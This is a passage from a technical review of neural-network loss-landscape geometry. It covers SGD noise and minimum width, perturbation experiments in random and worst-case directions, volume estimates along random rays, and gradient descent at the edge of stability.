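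A common approximation keeps only the curvature within each layer, which makes the Hessian easier to invert but can distort even the narrowest width. At (1, 1) in the two-weight example, all four entries of the Hessian are 1 and the sharpness is 2. Dropping the two entries that link the layers lowers the sharpness to 1 and makes the minimum look 1.4 times as wide. Granziol and Juarev tested this approximation on language models by comparing the Hessian-vector product Hv with and without the links between layers. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the typical error was 94 percent of the size of the correct result. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on code, it was 121 percent, and the two results pointed in almost unrelated directions.

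Even an accurate largest eigenvalue describes the curvature in only one direction. If the curvatures of all 168 million weights followed the Gauss–Newton power law from the first rank to the last, leaving out the separate head, the trace would be about 29 times the largest eigenvalue, and the mean curvature would be about 5.8 million times smaller than the largest. Under the quadratic formula, random noise would then have to be about 2,400 times longer than a displacement along the sharpest direction to raise the loss by the same amount. With the Hessian's exponent of 0.65, and all eigenvalues positive, this ratio of lengths would be about 280.

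## Experiments that use noise to trace the shape of a minimum

When training noise is equally strong in every direction, it can be used to measure a minimum's widths without second derivatives. One records the weights at every step after the loss has levelled off and computes their covariance, which then reflects the shape of the minimum, as the first section explained. The noise of ordinary minibatch training is stronger in some directions than in others, which can hide the relation between variance and width or even reverse it.

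### The variance along one direction

Let x be the displacement from the minimum along a Hessian eigenvector with curvature λ. The true slope there is λx. A minibatch gives λx + ξ instead, where ξ is random with mean zero and variance c. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes x to

x − η(λx + ξ) = (1 − ηλ)x − ηξ.

If ξ is independent of x, the variances of the two terms add. When x has variance s² before the step, it has variance (1 − ηλ)²s² + η²c afterwards. The variance stops changing when these two are equal, which gives

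s² = ηc / (λ(2 − ηλ)).

The formula holds for ηλ between 0 and 2. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the distance it started from, and x grows without limit. For small ηλ, the formula is approximately ηc/(2λ), which is the result of Mandt and colleagues, where c already includes the minibatch size.

A bowl with curvatures 10 and 0.1 is ten times as long in the flat direction as in the sharp one, so a Gaussian with covariance TH⁻¹ has 100 times as much variance in the flat direction. The table gives the actual variances for three kinds of noise at η = 0.01.

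| Noise variance c | Variance where λ = 10 | Variance where λ = 0.1 | Flat variance divided by sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in both directions | 0.00053 | 0.050 | 95 |
| λ | 0.0053 | 0.0050 | 0.95 |
| λ² | 0.053 | 0.00050 | 0.0095 |

The loss is the same in all three rows. With equal noise, the smallest covariance eigenvalue belongs to the narrowest direction. With c = λ², it belongs to the flattest direction, so using it as the narrowest width would pick the wrong direction. If c is proportional to λ^γ, the variance is roughly proportional to λ^(γ−1), so the order of the variances matches the order of the widths only if γ is below 1.

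### How the noise depends on curvature

When the loss is squared error, γ should be near 1 because the gradient for one example is the network's error times the gradient of the output. The variance of the gradient along a direction is therefore the average of the product of the squared error and the squared slope of the output, while the Gauss–Newton curvature is the average of the squared slope. If the errors are unrelated to the slopes, c equals 2L times the curvature, divided by the minibatch size.

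Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, point out that the noise covariance can't be exactly proportional to the Gauss–Newton matrix in general, but they found proportionality to be a good approximation. They compared the two matrices throughout the training of linear, random-feature, fully connected and convolutional models. Their similarity score, which is 1 when the matrices are proportional, stayed close to 1 in all four.

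Because of the factor 2L, the noise shrinks as the fit improves. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (Gross, Raulf and Räth, 2024) considers a one-layer linear network with more weights than examples. Such a network can fit every example exactly, and every example's gradient is then zero. The noise stops and the cloud shrinks to a point, however wide the basin is. Similarly, the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that the analogy with a fixed temperature breaks down for SGD under squared error because the strength of the noise depends on the weights.

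For cross-entropy, many papers have assumed that the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, usually on the grounds that both match the Fisher matrix when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, object that each training example has one fixed label, so to match the true probabilities the network would have to give that label a probability of exactly 1, which requires infinite weights. They also note that the units don't match. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 but the noise covariance by 100.

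In their theory, the noise covariance is proportional to the average of the individual examples' squared Hessians, whereas H is the average of the Hessians themselves. Squaring gives extra weight to the examples with the steepest loss. If those examples are steep in the same directions as the total loss, c grows faster than λ.

They tested this on small image classifiers, using the 200 to 1,500 steepest directions of one fully connected layer of about 2,500 weights at a time. A power law fitted well, with γ between 0.96 and 1.12 for squared error and between 1.08 and 1.51 for cross-entropy. They also derive a lower limit of 1 and an upper limit of 2 for γ, assuming that no example's Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. The inequalities behind these limits force γ into that range only if the power law continues down to arbitrarily small curvatures, so the few measured values just below 1 don't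 contradict them.

For the bowl in the table, the variance in the sharp direction would be about 1.5 times that in the flat direction if γ = 1.08, and about 10 times if γ = 1.5. Real minibatch noise therefore seems to lie between the second and third rows. The exponent also differed between layers of the same network, falling towards the output, so a single power law may not describe the whole network.

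### The inverse relation of Feng and Tu

An earlier experiment drew attention to this problem. In *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020; revised version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021), Feng and Tu trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They used cross-entropy loss, minibatches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.1. Once the loss was falling only slowly, they recorded the 2,500 weights between the hidden layers at every step for ten epochs (passes through the data).

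They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the eigenvectors of the cloud's covariance and ranks them by variance. The weights drifted steadily along the leading component and wandered at random along the rest. The drift occurs because moving that way enlarges the gap between the score of the correct class and the others, which keeps lowering the cross-entropy. With the drift excluded, the leading 35 components accounted for about 90 percent of the variance.

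To compare these variances with widths, Feng and Tu moved the weights along each component and computed the loss. The logarithm of the loss followed a parabola:

ln L ≈ ln L₀ + 4x²/F²,

where L₀ is the loss at the starting point and F, the flatness, is the length of the interval in which the loss stays below e (about 2.7) times L₀. In an equilibrium system with one temperature, variance is proportional to F². Feng and Tu found that it was roughly proportional to F⁻⁴. A component twice as flat as another should have had four times its variance, and it had about a sixteenth. The exponent was similar for other learning rates and batch sizes. The inverse relation also appeared with Adam, with momentum (which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one) and on CIFAR-10.

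Fitting a parabola to ln L changes what "flat" means, because L then grows as the exponential of a quadratic. At a distance F from the starting point, the fit gives a loss of about 55L₀, whereas the quadratic expansion of L gives 5L₀. The tolerance that defines F is also relative to L₀, so if L₀ is 0.001, the interval ends where the loss has risen by only 0.0017.

Near x = 0, the formula implies a curvature λ = 8L₀/F², so a variance proportional to F⁻⁴ is proportional to λ². For the stationary formula to produce this, c would have to grow as λ³, a much larger exponent than Zhang and colleagues reported for any network. A stationary cloud with independent noise therefore probably does not explain the full effect.

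Feng and Tu's own explanation is that each minibatch has its own loss landscape, and the minima of these landscapes are scattered around the minimum of the total loss. In a steep direction, the weights are pulled more strongly towards the current minibatch's minimum, so they move more. This theory gives F⁻², and Feng and Tu suggest that their simplifying assumptions and higher-order effects account for the difference from the measured exponent.

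### Explanations and challenges

Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, dispute the assumption that the noise in different steps is independent. Training usually runs in epochs, each of which uses every example exactly once. As long as the weights barely change during an epoch, its minibatch gradients average to the full gradient, so their errors sum to zero. If the error in one step points in some direction, the errors in the other steps therefore tend slightly in the opposite direction.

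When minibatches are drawn without replacement, the gradient noise nearly cancels over each epoch. This hardly matters in a steep direction, because the weights lose the effect of each push within a few steps. In a flat direction the effect lasts for more than an epoch, so the pushes cancel. Without momentum, the boundary between the two regimes is a curvature λ of about 3/(ηM), where η is the learning rate and M is the number of minibatches per epoch. Well below this curvature, the variance of the weights is about η²cM/6, where c is the variance of the gradient noise. This expression has no λ in the denominator, so if c is proportional to λ, the variance of the weights is too.

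With M = 1,000, the boundary for the bowl in the table is 0.3, and the bowl's flat direction lies below it. For c = λ, the cancellation reduces the variance in that direction to about a quarter of the value in the table but hardly changes the variance in the sharp direction. The variance is then about four times as large in the sharp direction as in the flat one, whereas independent noise of the same strength would make the two variances nearly equal.

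Kühn and Rosenow tested the theory on a convolutional network with 137,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They followed the weights along the 5,000 steepest Hessian eigenvectors for 20 epochs, after subtracting a steady drift. Above the boundary the variance was roughly constant, and below it the variance grew as λ to the power 1.08. They argue that their results differ from those of Feng and Tu because principal component analysis of a short run introduces large artifacts. Kühn and Rosenow also find an inverse relation, but it is weaker, close to F⁻², and holds only in the flatter directions.

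Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks*, defend equilibrium physics by replacing the loss with a different energy function. Any stationary Gaussian cloud is the equilibrium distribution of a quadratic bowl whose matrix is, up to a factor, the inverse of the cloud's covariance. That bowl matches the loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. This removes the conflict with physics, but the new bowl is defined by the cloud's covariance, so it gives no further information about the basin.

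Their simulation of a network with two hidden layers is more informative. They measured both the cloud and the gradient noise, then solved the stationary equation for the curvature. At a learning rate of 0.1, the variance fell with the rank i of the component as i^−2.5 and the noise fell as i^−1.3, which implies that the curvature rose as i^1.2. By this estimate, the components with the least variance were the steepest, the opposite of what Feng and Tu found, though the variance fell faster than 1/λ. Xiong and colleagues suspect that F describes the loss rather far from the minimum. But they inferred the curvature instead of measuring it, and their equation assumes settled weights and independent noise, assumptions that Kühn and Rosenow's results call into question for flat directions.

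Gross and colleagues derived an inverse relation between variance and flatness for a two-layer linear network trained on synthetic data with squared error. They found no such relation in a one-layer network, because the loss was equally steep along all the cloud's directions even though the variances differed. The relation can therefore arise without cross-entropy or nonlinear units, and in this model it comes from the coupling between the layers.

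A cloud can also be narrow in a direction where the loss doesn't rise. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) finds that along low-loss paths between two minima, the curvature increases away from the ends. Noise pushes the weights towards the less curved parts of such a path, with a force proportional to the effective temperature. The paper calls this force entropic because it vanishes without noise.

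The loss ½(1 + x²)(y₁² + … + y₁₀₀²) shows how strong the effect can be. Every point with all the y's at zero is a minimum, whatever the value of x, so the width along x computed from the Hessian is infinite. Under the density exp(−L/T), each y varies less when x is far from zero. Integrating over all 100 y's gives x a density proportional to (1 + x²)^(−50), with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The temperature cancels, so this width doesn't depend on it.

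### Controlled noise and exponential walls

Many of these complications come from minibatches, and an experimenter can avoid them by using all the data at every step and adding noise of known strength. Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023) did this in *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, using a network of about 900 weights and 300 random points with random labels from three classes. They trained the network with Adam until the cross-entropy was essentially zero, then switched to full-gradient steps with Gaussian noise of variance 2ηT added to every weight.

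In the notation above, this is c = 2T/η, and for small steps the stationary variance is T/λ. Whatever the shape of the loss, the weights eventually follow the density exp(−L/T) if the steps are small enough. For a quadratic loss with N stiff directions, the average rise in loss should be NT/2, its standard deviation should also be proportional to T, and the autocorrelation time of the loss should not depend on T.

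The loss behaved just like that of a quadratic bowl. Its average and standard deviation grew in proportion to T, and its distribution matched that of a bowl with N between about 20 and 60. This is far fewer than the number of weights, but far more than the three steep directions one might expect if there were one per class. N was also about twice the effective number of data points that contributed noticeably to the loss, which were the points close to a boundary between classes.

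The loss stayed correlated with its earlier values for longer at low temperatures, and this correlation time was proportional to 1/T over about four orders of magnitude. In a quadratic bowl the correlation time depends only on the curvature, so Jules and colleagues computed the Hessian at 1,000 random points visited by the weights. Its eigenvalues grew in proportion to T. A quadratic bowl has the same curvature everywhere, so the loss could not be one, even though its fluctuations resembled those of a bowl.

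Their explanation starts from the cross-entropy of a single example that the network already classifies correctly. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^f), where f is the score of the wrong class minus that of the right one. For a well-classified example f is very negative, and the loss is close to e^f. If f changes linearly with the weights, as aθ + b along some direction θ, the loss is

ℓ ≈ B e^(aθ), with B = e^b.

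The loss is almost zero for a long distance in one direction along θ and rises exponentially in the other. Differentiating the exponential twice multiplies it by a², so the curvature is a²ℓ, which is proportional to the loss ℓ. At a higher temperature T, the weights reach a higher loss, proportional to T up to a logarithm, and the curvature there is higher by the same factor.

To keep the weights from drifting away along the floor, Jules and colleagues put a hard limit at the far end, representing the point where the class boundary would meet another data point. Suppose this limit is at θ = −20, with a = B = 1. The weights then spread almost evenly from −20 to roughly where the loss equals T. At T = 0.001 this upper end is at −6.9, so the cloud is about 13 long. At T = 0.0001 it is at −9.2, so the cloud is about 11 long. In a quadratic bowl, the cloud would have shrunk by a factor of 3.2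 between the two temperatures.

The Hessian at the bottom is an even worse guide. At θ = −20 the curvature is 2 × 10⁻⁹, so at T = 0.001 the Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 700, while that of the actual cloud is less than 4. In the network itself, Jules and colleagues found a distance in weight space, the same at all temperatures, beyond which the loss changes sharply. When they switched off the gradient and let noise alone move the weights, the loss stayed near its minimum up to about this distance, then rose by orders of magnitude.

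The same linear approximation gives an effectively quadratic loss with squared error, so this failure is specific to cross-entropy. Feng and Tu also used cross-entropy, and their exponential loss profiles are consistent with this. Jules and colleagues limit their conclusions to a fully connected network classifying random data and leave structured data and other architectures to future work.

### Recovering width from a noisy run

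Feng and Tu's experiments, the replies to them and the thermal-noise study date from 2020 to 2024 and use networks that are tiny by current standards. The 2026 measurements of γ also come from small image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues expect the relation between noise and curvature to extend to transformers, with exponents that depend on the model and the layer, but they did not measure any. Meterez and colleagues calculated spectra of transformers from second derivatives, which don't show how a transformer's weights would spread under its own training noise.

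Even in the small networks, a covariance eigenvalue is a product of at least two things, noise and curvature, and one number cannot separate them. A second measurement can. Kühn and Rosenow define a correlation time for each direction, equal to twice the variance of the weights divided by the variance of their change in one step. Without momentum and with independent noise it is

2 × (variance of x) / (variance of one step's change) = 1/(ηλ).

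The noise strength c cancels. In all three rows of the table, the bowl's ratio is 10 steps in the sharp direction and 1,000 steps in the flat one, although the variances alone rank the directions in different orders. The narrowest direction has the shortest correlation time, whether its variance is large or small.

The method works best for the narrowest direction. With 1,000 minibatches per epoch, noise cancellation within an epoch would raise the estimate of a curvature of 10 to about 10.2, and of a curvature of 0.1 to about 0.4. Below Kühn and Rosenow's boundary, the ratio therefore gives only an upper limit on the curvature, and so a lower limit on the width. The formula also assumes that the direction is a Hessian eigenvector and that the loss is quadratic over the region the cloud covers.

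Repeating a run at a different noise level tests whether the minimum is quadratic. In a quadratic bowl with added thermal noise, doubling the temperature T doubles every variance and leaves every correlation time unchanged. In the network of Jules and colleagues, doubling T halved the correlation time. A covariance eigenvalue measured in that network at one temperature would not give the width at another, even though the fluctuations at each temperature looked consistent with a Gaussian.

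## Experiments that perturb trained weights in random and worst directions

During noisy training, the movement of the weights depends on both the shape of the minimum and the noise. An experimenter can separate the two by stopping training, adding a chosen vector to the weights and testing the network again. The result depends on the direction of the vector and on what the experimenter measures, and either choice can make a minimum look far wider than it is in its narrowest direction.

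### One-dimensional loss plots

The simplest experiment plots the loss L(w + tv) against t, where w is the vector of trained weights and v is a random vector with independent Gaussian entries. Li, Li and Zhan (2024) did this in *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* for image classifiers ranging from a two-layer network to a 101-layer ResNeXt. Almost every curve was a smooth V with the trained network at the bottom. Jagged curves appeared almost only for badly trained networks or where the loss was already worse than that of random guessing.

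The quadratic expansion explains the V. If g is the gradient at w, the loss changes by about

t (v·g) + ½t² vᵀHv.

Adding tv to the trained weights, where v is a random vector, changes the loss by approximately t gᵀv + ½t² vᵀHv, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. The first term averages zero, and the second averages ½t²σ² tr(H), where σ² is the variance of the entries of v. The trace is almost always positive in trained networks, and the second term grows faster with t, so beyond a short distance the loss rises on both sides. Li and colleagues drew 100 random vectors with σ = 1 and found that the changes in loss were centred on zero at t = 0.001 but almost all positive at t = 0.01. Their plots had 41 points between t = −1 and t = 1, and this step of 0.05 is too coarse to show anything except the rise.

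In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. In a network with 395,000 weights, Li and colleagues measured angles of about 89.75 to 90.25 degrees between random directions and the directions in which the loss falls. They found loss curves with other shapes only along directions they chose. Along the eigenvectors with the most negative Hessian eigenvalues, the loss of some partly trained networks fell slightly on both sides. Along the line to a separately trained network, the loss rose and then fell again.

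A random-direction plot therefore shows the average curvature and hides the narrowest direction. At minimum A from the second section, any two such plots would agree to within a few percent, but neither would show the steep direction. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a study of language-model training, averages its plots over 100 random directions because a single one may not be representative. Averaging reduces the scatter but doesn't make the steep direction easier to see.

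Random-direction plots can still track changes in sharpness. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 93 and 170 million parameters and computed the plots and the largest Hessian eigenvalue at early checkpoints. This eigenvalue jumped at the first update, then fell steeply as the plots widened, so the worst-case and average widths grew together. Later in training, a run with batches of 0.49 million tokens had wider plots than one with batches of 7.8 million.

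Zhou and colleagues used the same random vector at every checkpoint without scaling it to the size of the weights, so part of the widening could come from growing weights. If normalization makes the output independent of a layer's overall scale, doubling that layer's weights doubles the plotted width along directions in that layer without changing the function.

### Asymmetric valleys

One side of a V can be steeper than the other. In *Asymmetric Valleys*, He, Huang and Yuan (2019) call a direction asymmetric if, over some range of distances, the loss rises several times faster on one side than on the other. In a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, they found a direction with a slope below 0.2 on one side and above 1.5 on the other, at distances between 1.2 and 2.5 from the solution. They ran three kinds of network on two image datasets, five times each, and always found directions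 whose two slopes differed by more than a factor of two.

The asymmetric directions were found by drawing vectors whose entries all lay between 0 and 1. Vectors with entries between −1 and 1 were usually not asymmetric. If the entries are uniform between 0 and 1, the vectors lie about 30 degrees from the vector whose entries are all equal, so the search covers a narrow set of directions. Much of the asymmetry came from batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals using statistics of the current minibatch. Directions that changed only the batch-normalization parameters, 1.41 percent of the total, were usually more asymmetric than directions that changed only the other parameters.

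The Hessian does not capture this asymmetry, because the curvature along a line is the same in both directions. The loss eˣ − x − 1, for example, has its minimum at x = 0 and a curvature of 1 there. If the tolerance is a loss increase of 2, the quadratic approximation puts the edges of the basin at −2 and 2, but they are at −2.9 and 1.5. If the tolerance is 0.005, it puts them at −0.1 and 0.1, which is right to within two percent. The approximation is therefore accurate for small moves, but for large ones it overestimates the width on the steep side and underestimates it on the gentle side.

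The curvature also changes along the valley. In the same example it is eˣ, which is 0.37 at x = −1 and 2.7 at x = 1, so two solutions in one valley can look like a wide and a narrow minimum. Such a pair appeared when He and colleagues trained a 164-layer network with minibatches of 128 and then continued with minibatches of 32. Random-direction plots made the second solution look wider, but the loss had no bump along the straight line between the two, which suggests that they lay in the same basin.

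Solutions on the gentle side may also have a lower expected test loss than the minimum itself. Suppose the test loss is the training loss shifted sideways by 1, to the left or right with equal probability. The expected test loss in the example is then lowest at x = −0.43, because a shift from the minimum towards the steep side raises the loss more than an equal shift towards the gentle side. He and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that the shift is random and that the asymmetry persists near the minimum. Averaging the weights that SGD visits tends to give solutions on the gentle side. In one 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, the averaged weights had a lower training accuracy than weights from further SGD (97.5 against 99.1 percent) but a higher test accuracy (80.7 against 76.6 percent). On the other two networks, the gain in test accuracy was below two points.

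### Random and worst directions in language models

Chen and colleagues, whose random and worst-case perturbations of language models the first section described, also moved the weights in the direction that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) had moved them. They gave all three perturbations the same length, so differences in the results came from direction alone. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and an earlier version was titled *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (2025).

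Chen and colleagues tested the perturbed models on basic ability, mathematics, coding and safety. Along random directions, the scores stayed almost level up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Along the worst direction, they collapsed almost immediately. The distance at which they collapsed also depended on the test. Chen and colleagues describe initial training as creating a large basin for basic ability, and fine-tuning as creating smaller basins inside it for the abilities it adds. One set of weights can therefore have several widths, whereas a Hessian describes the loss on one set of data. Some fine-tuning moves the weights along nearly the worst direction, so a short move can remove an ability that much larger random noise leaves intact.

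The curves from Chen and colleagues have a flat floor and a sudden edge, unlike a quadratic bowl. But the curves show benchmark scores, which count each answer as right or wrong, so the flat floor doesn't show that the loss is flat. For example, if noise lowers a model's probability for the correct one of two answers from 0.7 to 0.55, its loss on the question rises from 0.36 to 0.60, but its score does not change.

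A smooth response to noise can produce both the floor and the edge. Suppose the correct answer to every question leads the next-best answer by 2 points, and noise changes this lead by a random amount whose standard deviation, s, is proportional to the noise. At s = 0.5, the model gets about 3 questions in 100,000 wrong. At s = 1 it gets 2 percent wrong, and at s = 2, 16 percent. When Chen and colleagues plotted the likelihood the model assigned to the answers, rather than its score, the surface was smooth. Their results therefore do not contradict the quadratic approximation. The position of the edge depends partly on how confident the model was before the noise was added.

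Chen and colleagues also concluded from 100,000 samples, with 99 percent confidence, that random noise of a fixed strength leaves the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, intact in more than 90 percent of directions. The noise strength is uncertain because the values in the paper's main text and appendix differ by a factor of ten.

Whatever the scale, the statement concerns typical directions. Even 44 random directions without a failure would support it, because if 10% of directions failed, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9⁴⁴, which is less than 0.01. No feasible number of samples could rule out a bad direction, because in seven billion dimensions the probability that a random vector has at least one percent of its length along a given direction is about e^(−350,000).

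### What random noise guarantees about the worst direction

Random noise does provide some information about the worst case, and Chen and colleagues use a theorem from the study of randomized smoothing to extract it. Let p be the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ perturbs every weight. Now move the original weights a distance D in any direction and add the same noise again. The average score is then at least

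Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

The bound describes the worst possible arrangement of failures, in which a flat wall through the round cloud of noisy weights separates successes from failures. If a fraction p of the cloud is on the successful side, the wall is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre. Moving the weights by D straight towards the wall brings the centre D/σ standard deviations closer to it, and the bound is the fraction of the cloud still on the successful side. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no other arrangement with the same p leaves a smaller fraction successful after a move of the same size.

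For p = 0.9, the wall is 1.28 standard deviations away. If σ = 0.003, a move of length 0.003 toward the wall leaves it 0.28 standard deviations away and lowers the guaranteed score to 0.61. A move of length 0.006 lowers it to 0.24. But a typical noise vector at this σ has a length of 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or about 250, and the model keeps an average score of 0.9 after random moves of that length. That length is about 84,000 times the one at which the guarantee for an arbitrary move drops to 0.61.

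Chen and colleagues compare the noise length of about 251 with a guaranteed region of about 0.01. Changing every weight by 0.00001 moves a model with seven billion weights by 0.84, far outside that region. The guarantee also covers only the average score of the moved model with noise added, so the moved model without noise could do worse.

The quadratic bowl has the same property. A move of length σ along the narrowest direction raises the loss by ½σ²λ_max, while noise of standard deviation σ in each weight raises it by ½σ² tr(H) on average. If no curvature is negative, the trace is at least λ_max, so the noise raises the loss at least as much as the move does. The two increases are equal when only one direction has any curvature, as with the flat wall. The noise is then about √d times as long as the move, or about 84,000 times for a model with seven billion weights.

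Real networks have many curved directions, so the gap between typical and worst moves should be smaller than this limit. Meterez and colleagues' transformers have 168 million weights, so √d is about 13,000, whereas the Gauss–Newton power law in the section on spectra gave a factor of about 2,400. The smoothing bound is therefore pessimistic, but average-case and worst-case width would still differ by three orders of magnitude if the loss were exactly quadratic.

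### Estimating volume along random rays

Random directions can also be used to estimate the size of a whole neighborhood. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) defines the neighborhood of a trained network, the anchor, as all the weights that can be reached from it in a straight line without changing the network's behavior by more than a set amount. This neighborhood is star-shaped, meaning it contains the whole line segment from the anchor to each of its points. For the two-weight network whose minima satisfy ab = 1, a star-shaped neighborhood of (1, 1) covers only a nearby stretch of the curved valley.

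Scherlis and Belrose measure the change in behavior by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra loss from using the perturbed network's probabilities when the anchor's are correct. They usually set the limit at 0.01 nats. The divergence is zero at the anchor and never negative, so the anchor minimizes it even if training stopped before reaching a minimum of the loss.

The basic method draws a random direction and searches along it for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the limit. With d weights, the volume is the volume of the unit ball times the average of rᵈ over all directions. This formula is exact, but an estimate from a feasible number of directions is almost always far too small.

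In a quadratic bowl with a million weights, half with curvature 100 and half with curvature 0.01, a random direction mixes both kinds almost equally, so its curvature is close to the arithmetic mean, about 50. The volume depends on the geometric mean, which is 1. Nearly every ray is therefore shorter than the radius of a ball with the correct volume by a factor of about √50, and raising this factor to the millionth power makes the volume estimate too small by about 850,000 orders of magnitude. The average over rays is still correct in theory because of extremely rare rays that lie almost entirely in the flat directions, but no practical sample would contain one. In real networks, the error can reach millions of orders of magnitude.

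Large overestimates of the volume are very unlikely, because an average of non-negative numbers rarely exceeds its expected value by a large factor. The probability of overestimating by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Any estimate is therefore a reliable lower bound, and the larger of two estimates for the same neighborhood is better.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by multiplying each random vector by a matrix, the preconditioner, so that more rays lie along directions they expect to be flat. They then correct for the uneven sampling. If the neighborhood is an exact ellipsoid, the ideal preconditioner is proportional to H^(−1/2), the matrix that turns a ball into the ellipsoid, and every ray then gives the exact volume.

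On a network with 4,810 weights, using the full Hessian of the KL divergence barely improved the volume estimate over random rays. Using only its diagonal worked much better, as did using the running averages of squared gradients that Adam stores. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and suggest that the flattest directions at the anchor may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the neighborhood. If so, the Hessian at the minimum poorly identifies the widest directions at a finite distance, even in a small network. The test is much less informative about the narrowest direction because that direction contributes little to the volume.

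Flat directions can make the volume infinite, so Scherlis and Belrose weight it by the Gaussian distribution from which the initial weights came. The result is the probability of drawing a network that behaves like the trained one by chance. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate it at

1 in 10^360,000,000.

This is about 39 bits per weight. The figure depends on distance from the origin as well as width, because the Gaussian assigns less probability to neighborhoods farther from the origin. The estimated probability is a lower bound, so the true probability may be much larger.

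Scherlis and Belrose found that the estimated volume of Pythia's neighborhood grew roughly as ε^(d/2) when they raised the limit ε, as it would in a quadratic bowl, whereas measured learning coefficients are below d/2. They attribute the difference to their use of KL divergence or to the Gaussian weighting, but the rays may also contribute. Each ray mixes all the directions, so the quadratic ones dominate the rise along it, even if many others have no curvature at the anchor. The length of a typical ray therefore grows as √ε, and its d-th power as ε^(d/2), whatever the true exponent is.

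The method distinguished an overfit network from a normal one. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and a "poisoned" copy with a penalty that encouraged it to fail on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned network generalized worse. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, around the time its validation loss diverged. The final difference appeared with and without the preconditioner, and even when they measured the divergence only on the ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

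Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, used plain random rays with a loss threshold and got the same result for poisoned networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Adding wrongly labelled examples equal to about three percent of the training set made the minima noticeably smaller. They then trained networks on more correctly labelled data and measured their basins in the loss landscape of a small subset. These basins were also smaller than that of a network trained on the subset alone, but the networks generalized far better. A small volume can therefore result from memorizing errors or from fitting more correctly labelled data. The plain rays here are also likely to be short for the reason above, so the measured ranking may follow the average curvature more closely than the volume.

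Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided rays by counting weight settings in binary networks, using a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. They tested the idea that training finds networks that generalize well because such networks occupy most of the low-loss region. If so, weights drawn at random from that region should generalize about as well as trained ones. Gradient-trained networks generalized better than randomly sampled ones, but the gap generally shrank as the training set grew.

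## Experiments on training: how long a quadratic model predicts, and what the sharpest direction does

Perturbation experiments examine a network after training. During training, the narrowest direction limits the step size, and the steps change how narrow that direction is. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so it explains the limit on step size but not the change in width.

### The largest stable curvature

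The section on noise experiments showed that, without noise, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement x along a Hessian eigenvector with curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. After t steps, x is (1 − ηλ)^t times its starting value. For a positive curvature, this shrinks towards zero if

λ < 2/η.

When the curvature is between 1/η and 2/η, x changes sign at every step but still shrinks. Above 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows. At η = 0.01, the limit 2/η is 200.

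Cohen, Kaur and colleagues illustrate the limit in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) with a bowl whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement along the steep direction by −0.8, and about 1 percent of it is left after 20 steps. At η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and the displacement grows to 38 times its starting value after 20 steps. The shallow direction converges in both cases, so whether the run diverges depends only on the narrowest direction. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each step, raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, which is 380 for η = 0.01 and β = 0.9.

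The limit also determines where gradient descent can settle. At the minima of the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², the sharpness is a² + b². With η = 0.05 the limit is 40, so weights close to (1, 1) settle at a nearby minimum, while weights close to (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is 100, move away. With η above 1, no minimum is stable, because every minimum has a sharpness of at least 2. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived an exact formula for the sharpness at every minimum when the network is a product of any number of matrices. They used it to observe the same kind of escape in these larger models. They note that the linear calculation no longer describes the weights once they leave the region where the loss is nearly quadratic. It therefore predicts that the weights will leave a minimum, but not where they will go.

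If a minimum is stable under full-batch gradient descent, its worst-case width √(2ε/λ_max) is at least √(εη). With tolerance ε = 0.005 and η = 0.01, this lower bound is about 0.007.

### Full-batch training at the limit

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness usually ends up at the limit in full-batch training, which uses every training example at every step. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With squared error and a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose during almost all of training but did not reach the limit of 600. They called this rise progressive sharpening.

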